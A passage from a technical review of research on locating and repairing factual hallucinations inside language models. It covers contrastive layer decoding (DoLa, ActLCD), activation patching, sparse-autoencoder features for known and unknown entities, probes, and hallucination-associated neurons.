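Huang's review covers 48 works that act on internal states, 29 of them from 2026. Some replace ITI's fixed vector with an edit that depends on the current activations, or restrict the edit so that it leaves chosen quantities unchanged. Huang cautions that such a restriction holds only at the point of the edit, and that researchers still have to test ordinary question answering after the remaining layers have run.

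### Contrastive decoding

Another family of methods leaves the activations alone and changes the scores from which the program picks the next token. Huang writes the general form as

s(w) = a·log p₊(w) − b·log p₋(w),

where p₊ is the prediction the method favors, p₋ is a reference prediction that is worse in some useful way, and a and b are weights. A token scores well if p₊ gives it much more probability than p₋ does. The original version took p₋ from a smaller model. Context-aware decoding uses the same model without the supplied document, which favors tokens that the document supports, whether or not the document is right.

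*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, takes both predictions from a single model. It uses the last layer for p₊ and an earlier one for p₋. To get the earlier layer's prediction, it applies the model's output head to the residual stream at that depth, a technique known as the logit lens. For each new token, DoLa picks, from a set of earlier layers, the one whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. Both weights are 1, so the score is log(p₊/p₋).

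Early layers may give high probability to words that merely sound plausible, while later layers add factual information. In an example by Chuang and colleagues about the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar across layers, but the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers.

Suppose the model is about to complete "The bridge collapsed in 18". The last layer gives "87" a probability of 0.5 and "79" a probability of 0.3, so the model would normally write "87". An early layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. DoLa's scores are

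- "87": ln(0.5/0.5) = 0
- "79": ln(0.3/0.05) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

and "79" wins. If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give it a probability of 6/7, or 86%.

A nonsense token can score highest when both its probabilities are small. With a late probability of 0.01 and an early one of 0.0001, it would score ln 100, or 4.61, more than either year. DoLa therefore discards any token whose late probability is less than a tenth of the highest, which here means below 0.05.

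The same arithmetic can also introduce an error. If the model had favored the correct date, "79", steadily at 0.5 while "87" rose from 0.05 to 0.3, DoLa would have chosen "87". Huang makes the general objection that growing support across layers can come from a fact, an instruction or a mistake. The score does not distinguish between these. Whether DoLa helps therefore depends on how often late growth favors the correct answer, which has to be measured and may differ between models.

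DoLa raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12–17 percentage points in four original LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and added only 1–8% to the time per token. In one case, it changed LLaMA-33B's answer for the signing date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July 1776 to the correct date, 2 August.

DoLa raised that same model's headline score, the share of answers that were both true and informative, from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. DoLa cut the model's "I have no comment" replies from 38.1% to 8.2% of answers, so the model gave more useful answers but also more false ones. The gain was clearer for LLaMA-7B, whose share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1% while nearly all its answers stayed informative. Chuang and colleagues also acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation a model learned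 in training.

### Later tests of layer contrast

Tests on newer models gave mixed results. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reported that DoLa reduced Mistral-7B's share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 53.8% to 42.9%. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) cites this drop as evidence against using one fixed form of contrast.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast between layers. He and colleagues also tested DoLa's filter for improbable tokens without the contrast, and it scored even lower, at 40.9%. All the altered versions also penalized repeated words, which the unaltered model did not. The filter or the penalty may well have caused the drop, and the contrast may have recovered two points of it. The same problem affects the improved scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa raised the score from 44.0% to as much as 48.5%, but the filter and penalty alone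 raised it to 46.9%.

DeLTa, the method proposed by He and colleagues, fits a straight line to each token's score over the last few layers and uses the line to estimate the final score, sometimes at a point half a layer beyond the end of the model. It beat DoLa on TruthfulQA for all three models they tested, though for Mistral-7B its score of 47.0% was still below the unaltered model's. On TriviaQA, it never beat the filter alone. It increased the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B from 30 to 154 milliseconds.

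Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, attributed DoLa's failures partly to applying its layer contrast at every token, including those where the model only needs to copy a word from the question. Their method, ActLCD, trains a small network to decide at each token whether to apply the contrast, using data that label the tokens that need it. The reward is 1 for correctly applying the contrast, 2 for correctly leaving it off, −1 for applying it unnecessarily and −5 for omitting it when needed. Training aims to maximize the total reward over a whole answer, so the network can account for how one token affects later ones.

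The table gives their results on TruthfulQA and LongFact. The TruthfulQA figure is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative. The LongFact score combines the accuracy of a long answer's claims with the number of true claims. "Ordinary" means always choosing the most probable token.

| Model | TruthfulQA: ordinary | DoLa | ActLCD | LongFact: ordinary | DoLa | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
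| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |

ActLCD improved every model on TruthfulQA, and the share of true answers rose by 5–13 points, so the gains didn't come only from fewer refusals. The improvement on long answers is much less convincing because GLM-4-9B got slightly worse, most of the other changes are small, and the test used only 120 prompts.

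DoLa raised Mistral-7B's score by 14 points in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test and lowered it by 11 in He and colleagues' test. The two groups used different versions of the model and different judges. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also always took the top-scoring token, while He and colleagues sampled at random. Even the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.0% in one paper and 28.0% in the other, a larger difference than most of the gains either paper reports. A developer who wants to use layer contrast would have to test it on their own model and questions.

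Correcting errors during generation may also be slower than the early results suggested. ActLCD took 3–5% longer per token than DoLa, an increase that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe as minimal. But it took 7–62% longer than ordinary generation, depending on the model, and DoLa accounted for most of the extra time.

### Revising the finished text

Some systems correct the draft after it is complete. RARR searches for evidence about the draft's claims and rewrites those that conflict with what it finds. Unlike ITI and DoLa, it can supply a fact that the model never learned.

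In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about the claims in its draft, answers them separately, and revises the draft to match. Answering separately is a sensible response to snowballing, because GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when shown them in isolation. But the answers come from the same memory as the draft, so a misconception is likely to survive. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that retried without outside feedback sometimes kept their errors or introduced new ones.

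Outside evidence matters most for facts that change. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, putting search results in GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy by 47.0 percentage points under strict marking.

By the time a draft is finished, an early mistake may have shaped everything after it. If a draft gives 1887 as the year of the Tay Bridge disaster and then describes the wrong storm, changing the date leaves the description wrong, and a thorough repair means rewriting the passage. Methods that act during generation can avoid this, but only if they act before the model builds on the mistake. ITI and DoLa never return to a token after it is chosen. The backtracking methods in Huang's review do, but they must generate part of the answer twice.

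## The case for intervening where the error arises

ITI and DoLa act on right answers as well as wrong ones, so both can damage correct answers. Some researchers propose a narrower repair. They argue that if an error enters the computation at an identifiable step, changing that step should fix it with less damage than intervening across the whole model.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) hoped that finding the source of factual errors would allow targeted fixes, such as editing a small set of weights, without making the model much less useful. Other papers apply the idea to individual MLP neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a set associated with hallucination, and *LANCET* (2026) aims to find the "source neurons" of an error and the pathways that spread it, so that the rest of the network can be left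 untouched. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), presents finding the components that cause a behavior and then changing them as a general way to improve models.

An early fix might also correct several statements at once. If attention picks up the wrong bridge in layer 10, the MLPs in later layers may retrieve that bridge's year, cause and death toll. Raising the probability of "79" at the output corrects only the year, while restoring the right bridge in layer 10 might correct all three.

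Intervening is difficult in practice mainly because parts of a model have more than one function. *LANCET* points out that a neuron that helps to create an error may also be necessary for correct reasoning, so even a precise change can impair that reasoning.

### Four meanings of "where the error arises"

Suppose a model with 32 layers is about to complete "The bridge collapsed in 18" with "87" instead of "79". A researcher looking for the layer where this error arises could be looking for any of four things, each of which is in a different place in this example.

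| Meaning | Test | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The error is first readable | A probe on this layer predicts the error better than chance | 6 |
| The error is caused | Replacing this layer's output with one from a correct run restores "79" | 14 |
| The wrong answer overtakes the right one | The logit lens favors "87" over "79" from this layer on | 23 |
| The model can no longer be turned back | Interventions that worked at earlier layers fail from here on | 28 |

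A probe can predict an error before anything in the model has caused it. The probe on layer 6 may be detecting only that the question is about an obscure bridge, which makes a mistake likely but doesn't determine which year the model will write.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) shows that the layer where an error can be read may not be the layer that causes it. In a model that answers questions about sound clips, about 59% of wrong answers had formed by a fifth of the way through the layers, and 85% before the output layer. But when the researchers bypassed one layer at a time, only the first was critical to accuracy. Bypassing any interior layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, or four answers out of 40. This test measured how well correct answers survive, so it is only indirect evidence about wrong ones, but it suggests that a model can form an answer early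 without any single early layer being responsible for it.

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) found cases in which the correct token appeared at intermediate layers and later layers suppressed it. In the vast majority of failures, though, the model never extracted the fact, so later layers had no correct answer to suppress.

The last meaning depends on the intervention. Adding a large vector in the direction of "79" after the final layer could still change the output. A claim that a model has passed the point of no return therefore has to specify which interventions no longer work.

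### Activation patching

To find out where an error is caused, researchers usually use activation patching, also called causal tracing. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures what changes. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt that it answers correctly and save its activations. Suppose "79" gets a probability of 0.70 in this good run.
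2. Run the model on a closely matched prompt that it answers wrongly. In this failing run, "79" gets 0.10.
3. Repeat the failing run, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the new probability of "79". Suppose it is 0.55.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position of interest.

The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

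(0.55 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

This figure depends on the scale. On a log scale, the same probabilities give a recovery of ln(5.5)/ln(7), or 88%. The shares for different layers also don't have to add up to 100%, since two layers may each restore the answer alone.

What the experimenter copies matters even more. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so copying it at the last position after the final layer reproduces the good run's output exactly and recovers 100% of the gap, wherever the error began. To isolate one layer's contribution, the experimenter has to copy only the output of its attention part, a(ℓ), or its MLP, m(ℓ).

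Researchers can also patch an activation from the failing run into the good one. This tests whether the activation is enough to break a correct answer, which may be much easier than repairing a wrong one.

Patching is limited as a method of correction because it copies an activation from a run that already contained the right answer. When a model gets a user's question wrong, there is normally no such run to copy from, so a practical method has to construct the missing activation in some other way. Hase and colleagues have also questioned whether the layer that patching identifies is the best one to edit.

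### Missing facts and wrong selections

Yu and colleagues' study remains one of the clearest attempts to use the location of an error to repair it, though it is now partly of historical interest because it used models from 2021 to 2023 with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They started from earlier findings that models recall a fact in two stages. First, MLPs in the lower layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Attention in the upper layers then selects the relevant item and moves it to the final position. For the Tay Bridge, the MLPs might retrieve 1879, 1887 and Dundee, and attention would have to select the right year.

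An error could come from either retrieval or selection. To distinguish them, Yu and colleagues used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries and applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they counted the fact as retrieved and attributed the error to selection. Otherwise, they attributed it to retrieval. Wrong selection accounted for 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J.

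That threshold is generous, since for Llama-2 the true answer only had to be among the top 320 tokens in one of 32 layers. For a question about a capital, many city names might rank that high even if the model hasn't connected the right city to the country, so some "selection" errors may occur because the model lacks the fact.

They then tested the two stages causally with a variant of patching. They added random noise to the subject's vectors, kept the noise samples that moved the model toward the true answer, and transferred the outputs of single components between the noisy and original runs. The paper is inconsistent about which run received the patch. Lower-layer MLPs had the largest effects on retrieval errors and upper-layer attention had the largest effects on selection errors, as the two-stage account predicts.

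The noise makes this weaker evidence than a comparison with a genuinely good run. For retrieval errors, an average of 86% of noise samples failed to make the models prefer the true answer, compared with 45% for selection errors. When noise does make a model prefer an answer it had barely retrieved, this may be luck rather than recall. The paper states that models were less certain when making retrieval errors, but its figures show slightly higher entropy for selection errors.

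The repair is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of the model's weights. For a question with true answer y and the model's wrong answer y′, it minimizes

L = L₀ − λ [ Σ log pₘ(y) + Σ log( pₐ(y) / pₐ(y′) ) ].

L₀ is the ordinary training loss on the question and its true answer, and λ weights the other terms. The first sum rewards MLPs in a chosen range of layers for favoring the true answer, as measured with the logit lens. The second rewards attention in another range of layers for favoring the true answer over the wrong one.

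Yu and colleagues trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly. They then tested it on paraphrases of those questions, to measure repair, and on questions it had originally answered correctly, to measure damage. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Repaired: ordinary fine-tuning | Repaired: with the extra terms | Still correct: ordinary fine-tuning | Still correct: with the extra terms |
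|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.8% | 47.6% | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.9% | 46.9% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | 34.4% | 43.8% | 86.0% | 89.4% |

The extra terms repaired more errors and did less damage in all three models, as supporters of targeted intervention would hope. On TruthfulQA, they raised the share of errors repaired by 4–11 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, but two of the three models kept slightly fewer of their correct answers.

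DoLa repaired only 17–27% of the errors on Natural Questions, but this isn't a fair comparison. The fine-tuned models were trained on the true answers and could learn facts they had lacked, whereas DoLa never saw those answers. The comparison also didn't test the extra terms at other layers, so the benefit may come from the additional training signal and have little to do with its location. The method also acts on both stages at once, and Yu and colleagues themselves concluded that an effective repair has to cover the whole recall process, which involves much more than one faulty layer.

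Later work made it less convincing that a broken component causes some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a false answer comes from a strong association learned in training, the internal process resembles correct recall. Only errors without such an association looked different. This fits the earlier data on selection errors, where the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one. If the Tay Bridge appears more often with 1887 than with 1879 in the training data, every layer may be working normally when the model writes "87".

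### How familiarity suppresses a refusal

Another line of research looks at how a model comes to answer at all when it doesn't have the fact. It relies on sparse autoencoders and similar tools. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant vector. Researchers call the directions features and interpret them by looking at the texts that activate them.

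In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

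These features affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing attention to the name in later heads that normally extract facts about the entity. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

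*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognizes the subject, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him.

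The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused.

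This is probably the best example of an error with an identifiable internal cause, and intervening on that cause stops the false statement. However, the model then refuses to answer instead of naming a paper that Karpathy wrote, so the intervention produces abstention rather than correction. In both studies, the features control whether the model answers, and neither study used them to recover a missing fact.

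The intervention can also suppress correct answers. Inhibiting "known answer" features on the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Underspecified". Using the method selectively would require first identifying the familiar names for which the model lacks the requested fact.

These adjustments were also large. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to produce a refusal about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

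### Suppressing concepts in the middle layers

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) investigated whether hallucinations originate in how models handle unclear input. When they shuffled the words of a text, a small language model activated more features than for the original, especially in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model imposing meaning that isn't there.

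To connect this with hallucination, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT summarize 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content the article didn't support, so the experiment concerns faithfulness to a document, not factual truth. They then tried to predict the score from the features the article activated in Gemma before it had written anything. Of the five layers they examined, layer 11 worked best and explained about 27% of the variation in scores. Layer 18 did no better than chance.

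They next picked the 10 features, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the prediction at layer 11, and set them to zero while the model processed each article. In the worst quarter of the summaries, 252 in all, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

*Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute where much of the work was done, presents this as a ready-to-deploy method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations". It compares the usual filtering of inputs and outputs to repairing an engine by checking only the fuel and the exhaust. The results are much more modest than the announcement suggests, since a score of 0.72 still indicates a good deal of unsupported content.

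Some of the improvement may not come from suppressing the chosen features. Suresh and colleagues selected the worst-scoring summaries, and almost any disturbance would make the model write a different summary, which would tend to score better than an unusually bad one. Suppressing 10 random features would show how large this effect is, but they don't report that comparison or what happened to the better summaries.

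One of their examples also suggests how the scores fell. In its original summary of an article about care for older people in Wales, the model invented a completion date for a review and claimed that the review was the first of its kind. With the features suppressed, the model wrote only that the passage was about the review and named the commissioner responsible. The false claims disappeared because the new summary was less specific. That may be acceptable in a summary, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a date.

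### Layers of commitment

If a model becomes committed to an error at some layer, an intervention should come before it. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, try to identify that layer. In one example, the prompt mentions a river and then a bank, but the model answers as though the bank were a financial institution. At each layer, the method finds concepts related to the residual stream and sorts them into C, which fit the intended meaning, and N, which fit the competing one. It then calculates a contextual alignment score:

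CAS(ℓ) = Σ over C of |cos(h(ℓ), e(v))| / Σ over C and N of |cos(h(ℓ), e(v))|,

where e(v) is the direction that the output head associates with concept v. The score is 1 if all the alignment is with the intended meaning and 0 if none is. The "onset" layer is where it begins a sustained fall, and the "inversion" layer is the first where it drops below 0.8. The "commitment" layer is the first after inversion from which it stays below a fixed threshold. In the river example, concepts such as "water" dominate at layer 15, and "money" and "finance" have taken over by layers 23 and 27.

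An earlier version of the paper called the commitment layer irreversible. The current version defines it only by a score that stays low, and Bhatia and colleagues did not test whether intervening after that layer could restore the intended meaning. The layer is therefore closer to the point where a wrong answer overtakes the right one than to the point where the error becomes irreversible. "Inversion" is also a strong word for a drop below 0.8, because at 0.79 the intended meaning still accounts for most of the alignment. Using absolute values is another problem, because a concept the vector points away from counts as much as one it points toward.

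Across examples, the final-layer score correlates with hallucination at −0.863. The earlier version reported exactly the same correlation for a differently defined score, so someone should recalculate it. The method also requires knowing the intended meaning in advance, and the tests relied heavily on deliberately ambiguous prompts. It may help explain such errors after the fact, but a system can't use it to determine which answer to restore.

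Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested whether errors can be reversed, although there the commitment to a wrong answer develops over successive tokens as well as layers. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two wrong completions. Because both kinds came from the same prompt, patching activations between them avoids the usual problem of matching different questions.

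Akarlar patched the residual stream at one layer just after the first generated token, using eight of these prompts with three trials each. At the most effective layers, patching an activation from a wrong run into a correct run made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials, while the reverse patch corrected the answer in only 33.3%. Averaged over all 28 layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%. Resampling alone gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, so the average corrective patch did only slightly better.

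Akarlar concludes that models fall into errors easily and that escaping them requires repeated intervention. Patching layer 20 at one step corrected 12.5% of the wrong runs, and patching it at four consecutive steps corrected 33.3%. But another experiment in the paper gives 29.2% for the same single-step patch. Each condition had 24 trials, so these figures correspond to 3, 8 and 7 corrections, which are too few to show that repeated patching helps.

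The difference between corruption and repair is large, but it may partly reflect how rarely the model answers these questions correctly. If wrong answers are much more common, almost any disturbance to a correct run could produce one. All of Akarlar's control experiments started from wrong runs. Patching a correct run with an activation from another correct run would show how often the disturbance alone makes a right answer wrong.

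## Do localisation methods find one place where errors arise?

Researchers have searched for the place where errors arise by using probes, activation patching and the selection of individual neurons, but none of these methods has yet found a single location that is consistent across models and question sets. The results also change with experimental details that shouldn't matter if errors had one fixed location.

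### Where probes read errors best

Recent studies mostly find that probes work better on intermediate layers than on the last one, but the best layer differs between studies. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each layer of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was consistently intermediate, but its position varied substantially between models and question sets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) had models read ready-made true and false answers, and also found that the best layer differed between models. Other detectors, including the one in *PARALLAX* (2026), use much later layers.

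| Study | Model | Layers read | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12–14 of 32 (best) | 38–44% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 14–16 of 32 (best) | 44–50% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 (best) | 64% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20 of 28 (best on one question set) | 71% |
| *PARALLAX* | Llama-3.3-70B | 48, 56, 64 and 68 of 80 (chosen) | 60–85% |
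| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | about 76 of 80 (chosen) | 95% |

The best layer is often only slightly better than its neighbors. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found an AUC of 0.943 at layer 18 and more than 0.93 at every layer from 17 to 21. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the best layer scored 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918. With differences this small, a modest change in the data can move the peak by several layers.

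The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues first probed the last token of each answer. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or even contradicting itself, so the probe read the end of that extra text. When they probed the last token of the first sentence instead, Llama's average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.88. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stops after one sentence, and its average rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. The two models' layer-by-layer curves also became more alike, so some of the apparent difference in where they encode errors came from how they end their answers.

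Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a layer without training a probe on each one. The rule estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent values needed to describe them, and picks the first substantial peak from the lowest layer up. It chose good layers in most of their tests, but it doesn't use information about which answers are false. They suggest that the peak marks the layers where the model represents abstract meaning. If so, those layers would be good for detecting errors but would not be where errors begin.

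A signal can be easier to read at a later layer than at the layer that created it, because the residual stream carries everything forward. Suppose layer 5 detects that a bridge is obscure and adds 2 units to the residual stream in some direction. If unrelated information in that direction has a standard deviation of 2 units and follows a normal distribution, a probe on layer 5 has an AUC of

Φ(2 / (2√2)) = 0.76,

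where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the next nine layers remove some of the unrelated information, so that by layer 14 the standard deviation is 1. The AUC is now Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The probe works best on layer 14, but the whole signal came from layer 5.

A probe may also detect something other than the error. *PARALLAX* warns about a medical benchmark in which GPT-4 could see the reference answer when it wrote the answer pairs. A direction learned from those pairs can reflect agreement with the reference's wording. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues found that a probe trained on ready-made answers reached an AUC of 0.943 on such answers. The direction separating true from false ready-made answers had an AUC of only 0.477 on text the model had written itself, no better than guessing.

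Lee and colleagues also compared these directions across datasets and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question. They take this as evidence that different types of hallucination have different internal signatures. But both halves of TruthfulQA share a format as well as a type of error, so differences in format between datasets could produce the same pattern.

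### How the settings of a patching experiment change its result

Activation patching tests causes directly, but researchers must make several choices that can affect the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested three of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the experimenter can make the model fail either by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was 2–5 times higher with noise.

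Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never does. They tested prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where certain attention heads copy the right name. These heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on normal prompts. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring some earlier heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement produced the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory.

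Results also depend on whether the experimenter measures the probability of the right answer or the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores before the softmax. After replacement, patching the last token of the subject had 4.3 times the effect of patching its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by score difference. Probability can also hide components that make the model worse. If the right answer has a probability of 3% in the failing run, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

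Finally, researchers often patch several neighboring layers together. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.4–1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The layers may act jointly, or the window may block corrupted information that a single patched layer lets through. Either way, the peak can't be attributed to any one layer in the window. Meng and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which traced factual recall to MLPs in the early and middle layers, corrupted inputs with noise, measured effects by probability and patched windows of layers. Yu and colleagues used a similar two-stage account of recall, which may locate recall more precisely than the evidence allows.

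Even a well-designed patch can't show that a location is unique. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a successful patch doesn't prove the activation is the only cause, and a failed one doesn't prove it is irrelevant. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the year 1879. Patching either one fixes the answer, so testing them separately identifies two sources. If the model instead needs both heads, patching only one fails, so the same test identifies none.

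Testing every component this way is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a component. This method assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines how that assumption can mislead.

The selected components can also depend on the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly resampled the data and searched each time for the circuit, the set of connections responsible for a behavior. The average Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.56. This is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were less stable in larger models.

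### Where a signal passes and where it comes from

Suppose an attention head in layer 14 moves the year from the bridge's name to the end of the prompt. It moves 1879 in the good run and 1887 in the failing run. Patching the head's output corrects the answer, although the head works the same way in both runs and the wrong year came from MLPs in earlier layers.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a method to separate these cases. It uses two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The prompt stays the same. The experimenter copies the weights of one component c from the trained model into the base model and calculates

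E(c) = [F(base with c replaced) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)],

where F measures how closely an internal activation matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 means that the weights of this one component restore the whole difference.

Activation patching and weight patching identified different parts of Llama-3.2-3B. On a task that required writing in capital letters, activation patching mostly found attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching found neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. When Sun and colleagues traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads, the neurons they found overlapped with those from weight patching by 35% on average across six tasks, and by 54% for the best-matching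 head. The heads apparently gather information from the early neurons.

Their work also shows that a fast estimate can miss many of the neurons that direct testing identifies. In a 13-billion-parameter model, testing individual neurons took about 20 days of computation, while a gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. But the two methods shared only 49% of their 1,000 top-ranked neurons, compared with 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

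The experiments concern instruction following, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination. The method would be hard to apply to factual errors because it detects only differences between the two models' weights. If both models learned the wrong year for the bridge in their original training, copying weights between them would not locate the error.

### H-Neurons

*H-Neurons* makes a much more specific claim about location. It reports that less than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons can predict whether an answer is a hallucination. A neuron here is one of the thousands of units inside an MLP. Each neuron j has an activation zⱼ and adds zⱼwⱼ to the MLP's output h, where wⱼ is a fixed vector. Its relative contribution is

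cⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖.

To find the relevant neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without refusing. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer. They averaged each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. Including the non-answer tokens helps to rule out neurons that are active whenever the model writes.

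The classifier minimizes the ordinary prediction loss plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The penalty drives most of the weights to exactly zero during training. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". Gao and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on trivia with those neurons switched off. This favors sets of neurons that the model can do without.

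The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
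| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
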